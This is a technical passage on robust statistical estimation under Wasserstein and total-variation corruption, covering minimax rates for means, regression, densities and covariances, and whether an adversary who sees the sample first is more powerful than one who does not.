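The sample mean is useless against replaced samples because total variation ignores how far a reading moves, so the adversary can shift the mean by any amount. A Wasserstein budget of order 2, ρ, limits the average squared distance the readings move to ρ², so longer moves use up that allowance faster than they shift the mean. Moving a fraction f of the readings by a distance M requires a budget of M√f and shifts the mean by Mf. With ρ = 0.1, the adversary can move 1% of the readings by 1, which shifts the mean by 0.01, or move all the readings by 0.1, which shifts it by 0.1.

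No permitted attack can move the sample mean by more than ρ in root-mean-square terms. The adversary can always shift the whole sample by ρ, which moves any estimator that shifts with the data by the same amount. No such estimator is therefore less sensitive to attack than the mean. The mean also has the lowest worst-case risk on clean data from this class, so the analyst does not have to trade accuracy on clean data for robustness.

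The median protects well against replaced samples but does worse here. Suppose ρ = 0.1 and we have unlimited data from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The adversary can raise the 16% of readings between 0 and 0.42 to 0.42 and leave the rest alone. The root-mean-square move over all readings is 0.1, and the median is now 0.42. Such a small move is enough because the median depends only on how many readings lie on each side of it, and many readings near the centre can change sides by moving a short distance. The table compares the largest errors of the two estimators on these data.

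| Budget | Sample mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, ε = 0.05 | unlimited | 0.126 |
| Wasserstein of order 2, ρ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.42 |

For small ρ, the median's error is of order ρ^(2/3), so the ratio of its error to the budget grows as the budget shrinks. At ρ = 0.01, its error is about 0.09, nine times the budget.

Random noise has a similar effect. *On the attainment of the Wasserstein--Cramer--Rao lower bound* (2025) compares the mean and the median on data from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. The median is more accurate on clean data in large samples, but the mean is more robust to small additive noise.

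Dobriban recounts earlier work by Zhu and colleagues and by Liu and Loh, which showed that Wasserstein GANs can be nearly minimax optimal under Wasserstein budgets. These generative neural networks learn to produce data close, in Wasserstein distance, to the data they were given. The exact theory shows that a simpler estimator, the plain average, is enough for a mean under squared loss and a budget of order 2.

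### Linear regression with shifted responses

The argument for coordinated shifts carries over to linear regression with a *fixed design*, where the analyst knows the predictors exactly. Each of the n responses is a linear combination of its predictors with d unknown coefficients, plus uncorrelated noise with mean zero and variance σ². The adversary can move the responses but not the predictors, and the root-mean-square move across the n responses can be at most ρ. The loss is the *prediction error*, the average squared difference between the fitted and true mean responses at the n design points.

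The minimax risk is (ρ + σ√(d/n))², and ordinary least squares attains it for every ρ. Least squares replaces the list of responses with the nearest list that the linear model can produce. This projection never increases the distance between two lists, so the fitted values move by no more than the responses did, and the triangle inequality then bounds the risk by the value above. The worst shift adds to each response c times the error in its fitted value, with the same c as before. For 100 responses, five coefficients, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the risk rises from 0.05 to 0.105. Of this increase, 0.01 is ρ², and the other 0.045 arises because the adversary can match its shift to the noise.

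The coefficients are a harder target than the predictions, because very different coefficients can produce similar responses. Let X be the table of predictors, with one row per response, and let λ be its smallest singular value, the least that the list of fitted responses can change when the coefficients change by one unit. Write R for the clean risk of least squares when the loss is the squared error in the coefficients. Chao and Dobriban show that

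max(ρ√n/λ, √R) ≤ √(minimax risk) ≤ ρ√n/λ + √R

Least squares attains the upper bound, which is at most twice the lower bound, so its squared error is at most four times the best possible.

Suppose there are 100 responses and two predictors, each with an average square of 1, and the predictors have a correlation of 0.98. Then λ² is 2, and an adversary with a budget of ρ = 0.1 can move the coefficients by 0.1 × 10/√2, about 0.71. If the predictors were uncorrelated, the adversary could move the coefficients by only 0.1. With σ = 1, the bounds above place the minimax risk for the coefficients between 0.51 and 2.01, and the prior method raises the lower bound to 1.47. The minimax prediction error is 0.058 whether or not the predictors are correlated.

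A second simulation used 10 responses, five coefficients and noise with variance 0.01. The prediction error of least squares again agreed with the formula, which gives 0.029 at ρ = 0.1, about six times the clean value of 0.005.

These results assume that the predictors are intact. Moving a predictor by 0.1 when its coefficient is 50 disturbs the relationship as much as moving the response by 5, so an adversary who can alter predictors may do damage that grows with the coefficients. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (2026) studies regression under a budget of order 2 in two settings. In the first, the adversary corrupts the sample and the analyst wants to predict under the clean distribution. In the second, the sample is clean but the analyst must predict under a shifted distribution. The budget in the first setting applies to every sample drawn, which is stricter than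 Chao and Dobriban's average over possible samples. The bounds hold with high probability for all permitted corruptions at once, including those the adversary picks after seeing the data.

### Other losses, other budgets and narrower classes

The exact formulas of 2023 apply only to squared loss. For absolute error, with n = 100 readings from a one-dimensional Gaussian with σ = 1 and a coordinated adversary with ρ = 0.1, the sample mean guarantees an expected error of at most ρ + σ√(2/(πn)), or 0.180. The shift that doubles the error of the sample mean proves that no estimator can guarantee less than 0.160, but it doesn't settle whether any estimator can guarantee less than 0.180. For independent shifts, the 2023 paper gives a lower bound for any increasing loss. For absolute error, that bound is (ρ + σ/(2√n))/4, which is 0.0375 here, while the sample mean guarantees about 0.14.

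The order of the budget also has to suit the loss. Suppose the budget limits only the average move, as order 1 does, and the analyst uses squared error. The adversary can then move each reading by 1,000 with probability 0.0001, for an average move of 0.1. Only about 1% of datasets of 100 readings contain a moved reading, but in those the sample mean is off by about 10, and its expected squared error over all datasets is 1.02 instead of 0.02. Rarer and larger moves raise the risk without limit. The mean has the same weakness when the adversary replaces samples, and dropping the largest and smallest readings would remove most of the damage. A budget of order 2 rules out this attack, because the root-mean-square move is 10, far above the average move of 0.1.

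A late 2025 revision of the paper extends the matching of loss and budget to a general setting. The budget limits a Wasserstein distance of any order r ≥ 1, with the length of a move measured in an ℓ_q norm. This norm is the ordinary distance for q = 2, the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates for q = 1, and the largest absolute change in any coordinate for q = ∞. The loss is the r-th power of the error's length in the same norm.

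The triangle inequality holds for all of these, and it again becomes an equality when the shift is proportional to the error of the sample mean. For coordinated shifts, the revision therefore gives the exact minimax risk and shows that the sample mean attains it. In the Gaussian example with r = 1, the exact risk is 0.180, which was only an upper bound for a budget of order 2. Independent shifts are harder because the average of separate moves has no equally simple formula for other norms and orders. For these shifts, the revision gives upper and lower bounds, which coincide when q = r = 2, the case the 2023 version had already solved.

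The exact results also depend on which clean distributions are allowed. The lower bounds use Gaussian data, so they hold for any class that contains the Gaussians with the permitted variance, and even for Gaussian data with a known covariance matrix. If the analyst knows that the data follow some other distribution, the sample mean may be a poor choice even without an adversary. For 100 readings from a Laplace distribution with standard deviation 1, the clean minimax risk is a little over 0.005, about half that of the sample mean. Under a common shift of at most 0.1, the minimax risk is about 0.015, compared with 0.020 for the mean, and the best estimator for clean data is still the best one. Under independent or coordinated shifts, it may no longer be best. For a uniform distribution, for example, the optimal estimator on clean data uses only the smallest and largest readings, and an adversary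 who can choose which readings to move will concentrate on those two.

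## For which quantities do small shifts cost more than their size?

Shifting the sampling distribution by at most ρ in order-2 Wasserstein distance adds at most ρ to the root-mean-square error of a sample mean. For some other quantities, the added error is much larger than ρ because a small shift can destroy the feature of the clean distribution that the best estimator relies on.

### The centre of a uniform distribution

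Let the clean readings be uniform on an interval of width 1 whose centre θ is unknown. The best estimator on clean data is the *midrange*, the point halfway between the smallest and largest readings. For n = 1,000, its risk of 1/(2(n + 1)(n + 2)) is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, while the sample mean's risk of 1/(12n) is about 8 × 10⁻⁵. The midrange is so accurate because the density drops abruptly to zero at both ends, which typically puts the extreme readings within about 1/n of the edges.

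If the adversary shifts every reading by the same amount, the edges of the distribution stay sharp. As with Laplace data, this adds only ρ² to the clean risk, for a total of 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ at ρ = 0.001. An adversary who shifts each reading independently can raise the risk more by blurring the edges.

In a construction by Chao and Dobriban, the adversary replaces the outermost part of the interval at each end, which holds probability τ, with half a bell curve of the same area. A fraction 2τ of the readings moves by distances of order τ, so the average squared move is of order τ³, specifically 0.139τ³. With a budget of ρ = 0.001, the adversary can use τ = 0.019, which blurs each edge over a distance about 19 times the budget.

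The smoothed curve still has its centre at θ, so the minimax risk under independent shifts is at least the clean minimax risk for the smoothed curve. The Cramér–Rao inequality gives a lower bound on that risk. It states that the variance of an unbiased estimator is at least 1/(nI), where I is the Fisher information, the average squared rate at which the log density of a reading changes with θ. Only readings in the blurred edges carry information. They make up a fraction 2τ of the sample and their squared rates are of order 1/τ², so I is of order 1/τ. For this curve it is exactly π/τ. The best estimator for the smoothed curve is unbiased, and therefore

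minimax risk ≥ τ/(πn) ≥ 0.614 ρ^(2/3)/n

for budgets up to about 0.13. With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.001, the bound is 6 × 10⁻⁶, which is 12 times the clean risk and four times the risk under a common shift of the same size.

The modulus of continuity does not capture this effect. Two uniform distributions with centres δ apart are at Wasserstein distance δ, so the limiting error is ρ and the modulus bound is only ρ², or 10⁻⁶. With unlimited data, an analyst could still find the centre exactly after the edges are blurred. With finite data, blurring makes the risk fall like 1/n instead of 1/n².

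For an upper bound, Chao and Dobriban (2023) use the midrange when ρ is small and the sample mean otherwise. An adversary who sees the sample can put the whole allowed shift into the lowest reading, moving it down by ρ√n. For n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.001, the reading moves by 0.032 and the midrange by 0.016, which gives a squared error of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. The guaranteed bound for the mean is 1 × 10⁻⁴, still 17 times the lower bound. The upper and lower bounds have the same order only if ρ is at most of order n^(−3/2) or at least of order n^(−1/2). Chao and Dobriban leave the range in between open, but conjecture that the average of the k-th smallest and k-th largest readings, for a suitable k, has risk of order ρ^(4/3).

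Averaging the m smallest and the m largest readings does better. The midrange is the case m = 1 and the sample mean is m = n/2. Sorting the clean and corrupted samples never increases the sum of their squared differences, so the adversary can change this average by at most ρ√(n/(2m)) in root-mean-square terms. On clean data its variance is

(m + 1)(2m + 1)/(12m(n + 1)(n + 2))

For n = 1,000, ρ = 0.001 and m = 55, the adversary and chance each contribute about 0.003 to the error, so the risk is at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. In general, choosing m near √3 ρn^(3/2) gives a risk of order ρ/√n, which is below the conjectured ρ^(4/3) throughout the open range. This bound holds even for coordinated shifts. In the example, the lower bound is about six times smaller than this upper bound, and the exact order is unsettled.

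### The height of a density at one point

Under Huber contamination, a density at a single point is fragile because the adversary can pile up bad readings there. A Wasserstein adversary has to bring readings from nearby, and in the results below the sampling distribution must itself have a smooth density. Let β be the smoothness of the clean density, as before. For one-dimensional data and a budget of order 2, Chao and Dobriban proved in 2023 that, up to constants, the minimax squared error lies between

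max( n^(−2β/(2β+1)), ρ^(4β/(2β+1)) ) and max( n^(−2β/(2β+1)), ρ^(2β/(β+2)) )

The two agree when ρ is at most n^(−(β+2)/(2β+1)), where the shift costs nothing in order of magnitude. For larger budgets they conjectured that the upper bound was the correct one. The 2025 revision showed that neither was. As Dobriban reports, the optimal order is

max( n^(−2β/(2β+1)), ρ^(2β/(β+3/2)) )

The table compares the three expressions for β = 2 and n = 100,000.

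| Budget ρ | Lower bound, 2023 | Optimal order, 2025 | Upper bound, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 |
| 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.0052 | 0.0100 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.072 | 0.100 |

The optimal estimator is again a smoothed count of the readings in a window of width h. Each reading contributes through a function of height about 1/h and slope about 1/h². The 2023 upper bound multiplied this slope by the average move, which gave an error of ρ/h². But only a fraction of about h of the readings lies near the window. If the adversary spends its whole budget on them, each can move by about ρ/√h, and the estimate changes by

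h × (ρ/√h) × 1/h² = ρ/h^(3/2)

Setting this equal to h^β, the error from the density's variation across the window, gives a width of ρ^(1/(β+3/2)) and the rate above. At β = 2 and ρ = 0.01, the best window is 0.27 wide, compared with 0.1 for 100,000 clean readings. Under a budget of order 1, the adversary can move the same readings by ρ/h each, so the 2023 upper bound has the correct order for that budget.

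No estimator can do better, because an adversary can hide a bump of width h and height h^β. At β = 2 and h = 0.27, the bump contains about 1.9% of the readings. Carrying these readings across the whole width of the window would take a budget of about 0.037. The adversary can get the same result with a budget of only 0.010 by moving all the readings in the window, 27% of the sample, by about 0.019 each. The hidden bump is 0.072 high, and the square of that height is the 0.0052 in the table. The steps that GPT-5 Pro suggested to Dobriban included the sharper upper bound and the optimal transport method for computing the budget that such a gradual flow takes.

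In d dimensions with a budget of order r, the corruption term becomes ρ^(2β/(β+1+d/r)). The error grows with dimension because the window contains only a fraction h^d of the readings, so the adversary can move each one further. At β = 2, r = 2 and ρ = 0.01, the term rises from 0.005 in one dimension to 0.1 in ten.

### Variances and rare large values

Every attack in the next table uses an order-1 budget of ρ = 0.01. The clean readings have mean 0, and the adversary moves a few readings near 0, all in the same direction.

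| Share of readings moved | Distance | Change in the mean | Change in the average square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.0001% | 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 |

A budget of order 1 limits the average distance that points move, which limits the change in the mean. The change in the average square also depends on how far individual points move, so the sample variance can have unlimited error under this budget. A budget of order 2 again prevents this by limiting the change in the root of the average square to ρ. If the average square starts at 1, it can then change by roughly 2ρ.

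Zhu and colleagues study the order-1 problem under the assumption that the fourth moment is at most σ⁴ in every direction. The quantity of interest is the matrix of second moments, and the loss is its largest error over all directions. They prove that a minimum distance estimator has an error from corruption of order

σ^(4/3) ρ^(2/3)

even when the adversary sees the sample first. The sampling error is of order σ²√(d log d/n) once n exceeds about (d log d)².

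The power 2/3 can be derived from two clean distributions. In one, every reading is 0. In the other, a fraction f of the readings equals M. The adversary can hide the difference by moving these readings to 0. This is a shift of size fM, so fM can be as large as ρ. The fourth-moment assumption requires fM⁴ ≤ σ⁴. Both limits are reached at M = σ^(4/3)/ρ^(1/3), where the second moments differ by fM² = σ^(4/3)ρ^(2/3). For σ = 1 and ρ = 0.01, about 0.2% of the readings equal 4.6, and the second moment is either 0 or 0.046. An analyst who sees only zeros must be off by at least 0.023 in one of the two cases. If the kth moment is bounded instead of the fourth, the same calculation gives ρ^(1−1/(k−1)), which approaches ρ as k grows.

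The proof of the upper bound adapts the midpoint argument behind resilience, but moves mass instead of deleting it. Zhu and colleagues observe that deleting readings has the same effect on the mean as moving them to the mean of the rest. They therefore define a *friendly* perturbation for a given function, such as the squared reading in one direction. It moves points so that each point's function value ends up between its old value and the new average.

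Any two distributions within distance t of each other have a common friendly perturbation at distance at most t from both. To construct it, we pair the points of the two distributions so that the average distance between paired points is as small as possible, and fix a target level. On the line segment between each pair, we choose the point whose function value is closest to that level. For some level, the average function value of the chosen points equals the level. If friendly perturbations of size 2ρ change the second moment of every clean distribution only slightly, then any two clean distributions within 2ρ of each other have similar second moments.

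### Gaussian data and Wasserstein GANs

A Gaussian clean class rules out rare large values, and the error is again proportional to ρ. If the readings are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s, their absolute values average 0.80s. Moving a reading changes its absolute value by no more than the distance moved, so an order-1 adversary can change this average by at most ρ. Dividing the average by 0.80 gives s to within 1.25ρ, and squaring the result gives the variance to within about 2.5ρ when s is near 1. For standard deviations up to 1, 2.5ρ is also the limiting error for the variance, to leading order. The next table compares this error with a lower bound for the larger class in which the analyst knows only that the fourth moment is at most 3, its value for a standard normal distribution.

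| Budget ρ | Limiting error in the second moment, Gaussian | Same, fourth moment at most 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.025 | at least 0.053 |
| 0.001 | 0.0025 | at least 0.011 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00025 | at least 0.0025 |

The absolute value works where the square fails because its slope never exceeds 1. A duality theorem extends this idea: the Wasserstein distance of order 1 between two distributions is the largest difference between the averages of any function with slope at most 1 under the two distributions. *Robust W-GAN-Based Estimation Under Wasserstein Contamination* (Liu and Loh, 2021) uses this theorem to estimate covariance matrices in many dimensions.

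Their tool is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which has two models. The *generator* turns random noise into artificial data, and the *critic* gives every data point a score. Training adjusts the critic to widen the gap between the average scores of real and artificial data, and adjusts the generator to narrow it. A Wasserstein GAN limits how fast the critic's score can change as the data point moves. By the duality theorem, the widest possible gap is then proportional to the Wasserstein distance, so the generator with the smallest gap is a minimum distance estimator in the sense of Donoho and Liu.

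For covariance estimation, the generator multiplies standard normal noise by a matrix, and the trained matrix determines the estimate. A critic that could use every function of limited slope would need far too much data, because the distance between a sample and its source distribution shrinks no faster than about n^(−1/d), which is still 0.87 for a million samples in 100 dimensions. Liu and Loh therefore restrict the critic to a neural network with bounded weights. Its first layer maps each weighted sum of the coordinates to a value between 0 and 1, so moving a reading from 10 to a million barely changes its score.

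With high probability, the error is of order

max( √(d/n), ρ )

provided that d/n and ρ are small. The result holds for the mean of a Gaussian with identity covariance, and for a covariance matrix whose eigenvalues lie between fixed positive limits, where the loss is again the largest error over all directions. A lower bound from the clean risk and the modulus has the same order, so the rate is optimal. If only a few coordinates of the mean are nonzero, a critic that looks at only a few coordinates at a time reduces the sampling term and leaves ρ unchanged. The guarantee doubles with each extra layer of the critic, so the shallowest network has the best one.

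For the mean, the method's rate is no better than that of the sample mean, whose expected error is at most ρ + √(d/n) under the same budget. For the covariance matrix, it replaces an estimator whose worst-case error is unbounded. The guarantee assumes that training finds the best generator and critic, which is not certain for neural networks. Pittas and Pensia therefore describe this work as a statistical result without a computationally efficient algorithm.

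### Regression when the predictors can move

The regression results in the previous section assume fixed predictors. If the predictors are random and the adversary can move them too, the analyst must know in advance that the coefficients are bounded. Suppose that Y = bX exactly, where X is normal with standard deviation close to 1. Shrinking every predictor by 1% uses an order-1 budget of 0.008 and makes the data look like clean data with coefficient 1.01b. Any estimate misses one of the two coefficients by at least 0.005b. For b = 50, the miss adds about 0.06 to the average squared prediction error, and for b = 5,000 it adds more than 600.

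Zhu and colleagues assume that the coefficient vector has length at most R and that the predictors and residuals have bounded third moments in every direction. If the average squared residual is at most σ₂², their minimum distance estimator predicts clean responses with an average squared error of at most σ₂² plus a term of order √ρ. The constant in that term grows at least as fast as R^(5/2) for large R. This is the same √ρ rate that bounded third moments give for second moments, since prediction error is the second moment of the residual.

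Liu and Loh note that this work contains no lower bounds for the minimax risk, but an example shows that a squared prediction error of order √ρ is unavoidable. Let the predictor equal M for a fraction f of the readings and 0 for the rest, with a coefficient of either 0 or 1 and no noise. An adversary can make the two cases identical by changing the response at the rare readings to M/2, which uses fM/2 of the budget. If this equals ρ = 0.01 and the predictor's third moment is 1, M is 7.1 and f is 0.28%. Whatever coefficient the analyst reports, the squared prediction error on clean data is at least 0.035 in one of the cases. Under the order-2 budget of the fixed-design results, ρ = 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the squared limiting error. The adversary in this example moves only responses, so the larger error comes from the order-1 budget, which allows larger changes to the few readings with extreme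 predictors.

Sampling error again acts like an increase in the budget, this time of order √(d/n) + n^(−1/4) for fixed moments and R. For d = 100 and ρ = 0.01, the first term falls to ρ at a million samples and the second at a hundred million. The n^(−1/4) term comes from the upper bound, and a better analysis or estimator might remove it.

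## Does it matter whether the adversary sees the sample first?

An algorithm that is safe against an oblivious adversary can fail completely against an adaptive one. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) give an artificial example in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*. An algorithm takes 10,000 tosses of a fair coin as input and outputs "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100, which happens about 1% of the time. An oblivious adversary with a budget of 0.05 can bias the coin, but the number of heads still varies by about 50 in either direction, so the chance of a "yes" stays near 1%. An adaptive adversary counts the heads first, so it can get a "yes" every time by changing at most 50 tosses, a tenth of its budget.

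Against an oblivious adversary, the algorithm must be likely to succeed on a sample from each permitted distribution Q, so it can fail on some samples as long as no permitted Q is likely to produce one of them. Against an adaptive adversary, there must be a high probability that no permitted change to the clean sample makes the algorithm fail.

### One definition for both adversaries

*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2026) defines both adversaries with a single *cost function*. The cost of changing a reading x to y is never negative, is zero if y = x, and is infinite if the adversary is not allowed to make that change.

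- The adaptive adversary sees the clean sample x₁, …, xₙ and may turn it into any y₁, …, yₙ for which the average of cost(xᵢ, yᵢ) is at most 1.
- The oblivious adversary picks a distribution Q for which some coupling of a clean reading x and a corrupted reading y has an expected cost(x, y) of at most 1. The analyst receives n independent draws from Q.

Both adversaries know the clean distribution and the algorithm. The next table shows how the common kinds of corruption fit the definition. Its last column gives K, the largest number of different values any one reading can take after corruption.

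| Corruption | Cost of a permitted change | Forbidden changes | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement (total variation) | 1/ε | none | number of possible readings |
| Labels only | 1/ε to change the label | changing the input | number of labels |
| Deletion | 1/ε to turn a reading into a blank | all others | 2 |
| Addition | 0 to turn a blank into a reading | changing a genuine reading | number of possible readings, plus 1 |

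If every change has cost 1/ε, an average cost of 1 lets the adversary change a fraction ε of the readings. The oblivious version is then exactly a total variation budget of ε. For additions, the clean distribution produces a blank with probability ε, and the adversary fills in the blanks arbitrarily. Blanc and Valiant show that the small variation in the number of blanks between samples makes no real difference. A Wasserstein budget of order 2 also fits this framework, with a cost of (distance moved)²/ρ², although the coordinated shifts discussed earlier have to meet the budget only on average over samples.

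### Running the algorithm on a random subsample

Blanc and colleagues asked whether one can always convert an algorithm that withstands the oblivious adversary into one that withstands the adaptive adversary. In the conversion they proposed, the analyst collects a larger sample of N readings, lets the adversary corrupt it, and runs the original algorithm on n readings picked at random. In the coin example, an adversary who corrupts 5% of a million tosses can't control how many heads are in a random 10,000 of them, so the chance of a "yes" returns to about 1%.

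They proved that this works when the adversary can only add readings, and conjectured it for other corruptions. Blanc and Valiant proved the general result, with

N of order n⁴(ln K)²/τ⁴

where τ is the permitted discrepancy. Take any clean distribution and any yes-or-no question about the output, such as whether the estimate is off by more than 0.1. The highest probability of "yes" that the adaptive adversary can bring about with N readings is within τ of the highest that the oblivious adversary can bring about with n.

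This result is more useful for showing polynomial growth than as a practical method. For n = 100, τ = 0.1 and deletions, where K = 2, the formula gives about half a trillion readings, before accounting for the unspecified constant.

The proof has to show that the adaptive and oblivious adversaries are about equally powerful. An adaptive adversary can imitate an oblivious one by corrupting each reading as the oblivious adversary's coupling prescribes. The average cost of doing this is 1, which is the budget, but some samples exceed it. Undoing an average of 5√N changes is enough to bring the cost back within the budget, and a random subsample of n of the N readings includes an undone change with probability at most 5n/√N.

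The converse is harder because a single Q may not be able to imitate the adaptive adversary. Suppose that the coin is fair and the budget is 1/2. The adaptive adversary can turn every sample into all heads or all tails, whichever takes fewer changes. Two tosses picked from the result always agree and are heads half the time, which is impossible for independent draws from one Q. But an oblivious adversary who chooses at random between a coin that always lands heads and a coin that always lands tails produces pairs with the same distribution. Blanc and Valiant show that choosing Q at random can always imitate the subsample to within τ. At least one of the possible Qs must do at least as much harm as the random choice does on average, so a single Q does nearly as much harm as the adaptive adversary.

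To construct the random choice, they reveal the values of k randomly chosen readings in the corrupted sample and treat each possible outcome as a separate case. In each case, the rest of the subsample must look like independent draws, and the distribution of those draws must be one that the oblivious adversary may use. Revealing more readings helps with independence, because it uses up whatever the readings have in common. With a suitable number of revealed readings, at most k, the average total variation distance from independent draws is at most

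n√(ln K/(2k)) + 2nk/N

Revealing too much is harmful, though. If the analyst knew all N readings, the subsample would come from a list of N points, which may be nothing like a permitted Q. But k readings give only about k ln K units of information about the other N − k clean readings, which is very little for each one. The distance from a permitted distribution is therefore at most

n√(k ln K/(2(N − k))) + 2nk/N

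The first bound requires k of order n² ln K/τ². The second then requires N of order n²k ln K/τ², which gives the n⁴ in the theorem.

The sample size that subsampling needs must depend on K. Blanc and colleagues consider readings that are lists of d signs and an algorithm that outputs "yes" only if every reading in its sample closely resembles another one. Random lists rarely resemble each other or anything chosen in advance, but an adversary who sees them can add lists that each resemble many of the clean ones. Subsampling does not stop this attack unless N is at least of order n ln K/(ln n)². They also proved that if any algorithm with N readings matches the original one, then subsampling from order N² readings does too, so other conversions can reduce the sample size at most quadratically.

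### Tasks that need a larger sample

The sample size sometimes has to grow, for example when the task is to count how many different values a distribution can produce. Blanc and Valiant consider a clean distribution that is uniform over an unknown set of at most M numbers, and an adversary who can delete half. Suppose the set has either 1,000,000 members or 10,000.

An oblivious adversary deletes half of the probability, which at most doubles the probability of each remaining number. The 300 readings form 44,850 pairs. If the set has a million members, each pair matches with probability at most two in a million, so the chance of any repeat is at most 9%. If the set has 10,000 members, a repeat appears about 99% of the time. The analyst can therefore tell the two cases apart by checking for repeats.

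An adaptive adversary deletes the repeats. In a clean sample of 10,000 readings from the smaller set, about 6,300 different numbers appear. The adversary keeps one copy of 5,000 of them, and does the same with a sample from the larger set. If the smaller set is a random part of the larger one, the two remaining samples have the same distribution, so the analyst cannot tell which set the 5,000 readings came from. In general, estimating the size of the set up to a constant factor takes about √M readings against oblivious deletion, ignoring logarithms, and about M against adaptive deletion.

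Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, found a gap in a more standard problem. The readings are Gaussian in d dimensions with variance 1 in every direction, and the analyst must decide whether the mean is zero or at least δ away from zero in an unknown direction. Without corruption this takes about √d/δ² readings, far fewer than the d/δ² needed to estimate the mean to within δ. With a corrupted fraction ε somewhat smaller than δ, the required sample sizes are, up to logarithms,

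adaptive: max( √d/δ², dε²/δ⁴ )

oblivious: max( √d/δ², dε³/δ⁴, min( d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/δ^(8/3), dε/δ² ) )

The table gives their values for d = 10,000 and δ = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Estimating the mean to within 0.1 would take about a million readings against either adversary.

| ε | Oblivious | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.02 | 16,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.05 | 29,000 | 250,000 |

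When ε and δ are both close to 1/√d, the task takes about d^(3/2) readings against the oblivious adversary and about d² against the adaptive one. The adaptive sample size is therefore about the oblivious one raised to the power 4/3.

The gap arises because the test relies on a very small signal. With 30,000 readings, the squared length of the clean sample mean averages d/n = 0.333 if the true mean is zero and 0.343 if it is 0.1 away. Random variation is only about 0.005, so the test can detect the difference of 0.01. An adaptive adversary can replace 5% of the readings with ones that lie, on average, one standard deviation further in the direction of the sample mean. This lengthens the sample mean from 0.577 to 0.627 and raises its squared length by 0.06, six times the difference the test must detect. If the adversary had to choose the direction before seeing the sample, that direction would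 be almost perpendicular to the sample mean, and the squared length would rise by only about 0.003. In general, the adaptive adversary adds about 2ε√(d/n) to the squared length, which stays below δ² only if n is at least of order dε²/δ⁴.

An oblivious adversary can also place outliers opposite the true mean to cancel the signal. This increases the spread of the readings in the direction of the sample mean, so the test of Canonne and colleagues checks the spread as well as the length. Using the whole sample to filter out suspicious readings would make the remaining clean readings depend on the bad ones, which destroys the advantage of facing an oblivious adversary. Canonne and colleagues therefore split the sample, choose the filter from one half and apply it to the other.

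The lower bound for the adaptive adversary holds even if it can only add readings, so the gap comes from seeing the sample, not from being able to delete readings. Canonne and colleagues suggest that keeping training data secret could be a partial defence against poisoning, but Blanc and Valiant's theorem limits the benefit of secrecy to a polynomial factor in the sample size. The benefit may be smaller still in practice, because the test that attains the oblivious rate takes exponential time. Canonne and colleagues also prove that a broad family of fast tests needs the adaptive sample size even under Huber contamination.

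The gap between adaptive and oblivious adversaries depends on the direction of the mean being unknown. It nearly closes when the analyst only has to choose between two fixed distributions. According to *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, the sample size needed against an adaptive adversary with budget ε lies, up to constants, between the sizes needed against oblivious adversaries with budgets 0.99ε and 1.01ε. The same holds for any other fixed margin, with constants that depend on the margin. When the budgets are equal, the sample size needed against the adaptive adversary is at most quadratic in the size needed against the oblivious one.

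### A class that no sample size can rescue

Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, construct a class of distributions for which the gap is infinite. The analyst wants to learn the whole distribution with a total variation error of at most a fixed multiple of the budget, plus an amount that shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

Each distribution in the class usually produces a fixed point that carries no information. With probability close to 1/j, it produces a member of a finite set B. With a much smaller probability 1/g(j), where g grows faster than j, it produces a label that identifies B. On clean data, the analyst waits for the label and then knows the distribution exactly.

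An oblivious adversary can add false labels, but it has to choose the false set before seeing the sample. If the true set B is very large and the false label names a much smaller set inside it, almost all the readings from B fall outside the smaller set, so the analyst can reject the false label. Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2023 that any class learnable from clean data remains learnable under oblivious additions.

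An adaptive adversary looks at which members of B are in the sample, then picks a small set that contains all of them and adds the label of that set. If the small set is the true one, it adds the label of B instead. Either way, the analyst sees two labels and readings that fit both sets. The class includes sets large enough for any sample size, so the readings contain no repeats that would reveal the size of the set. The adversary needs a budget of only about 1/g(j), but the analyst's error is of order 1/j. The ratio of the error to the budget grows without limit as j increases, so no fixed multiple of the budget bounds the error.

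This does not contradict the equivalence theorem. Under additions, K is the number of possible readings, which is infinite here, so the theorem gives no finite N. It would give one on any domain of fixed size. Under deletions, K is 2 even on an infinite domain, so the theorem rules out a separation of this kind. An oblivious adversary can already defeat learners of this class by deleting the labels.

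### Means and other averages

In mean estimation, letting the adversary see the sample first usually changes the error rate only by a constant factor. The usual proofs bound the effect of every possible corruption at once. For example, the minimum distance estimator based on the share of the data on each side of every hyperplane has the same guarantee against both adversaries, because replacing a fraction ε of the data points changes each share by at most ε, whatever the adversary knew. The rate max(d/n, ε²) for a Gaussian mean therefore holds under adaptive replacement as well as Huber contamination.

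The mean test also shows why estimation is less sensitive than testing to an adversary who sees the sample first. The adaptive push that ruined the test increased the error of the sample mean only from 0.577 to 0.627, which hardly matters for estimation. Even when the push lines up with the existing error, the total squared error is at most twice the sum of the two squared errors, as with coordinated Wasserstein shifts.

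Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, prove the same for vectors of proportions, such as the vote shares in an election poll. If at most s candidates receive any votes, the minimax errors are of order

- √(s/n) + ε in total variation distance,
- √(1/n) + ε in ordinary Euclidean distance,
- √(s/n) + √ε in Hellinger distance.

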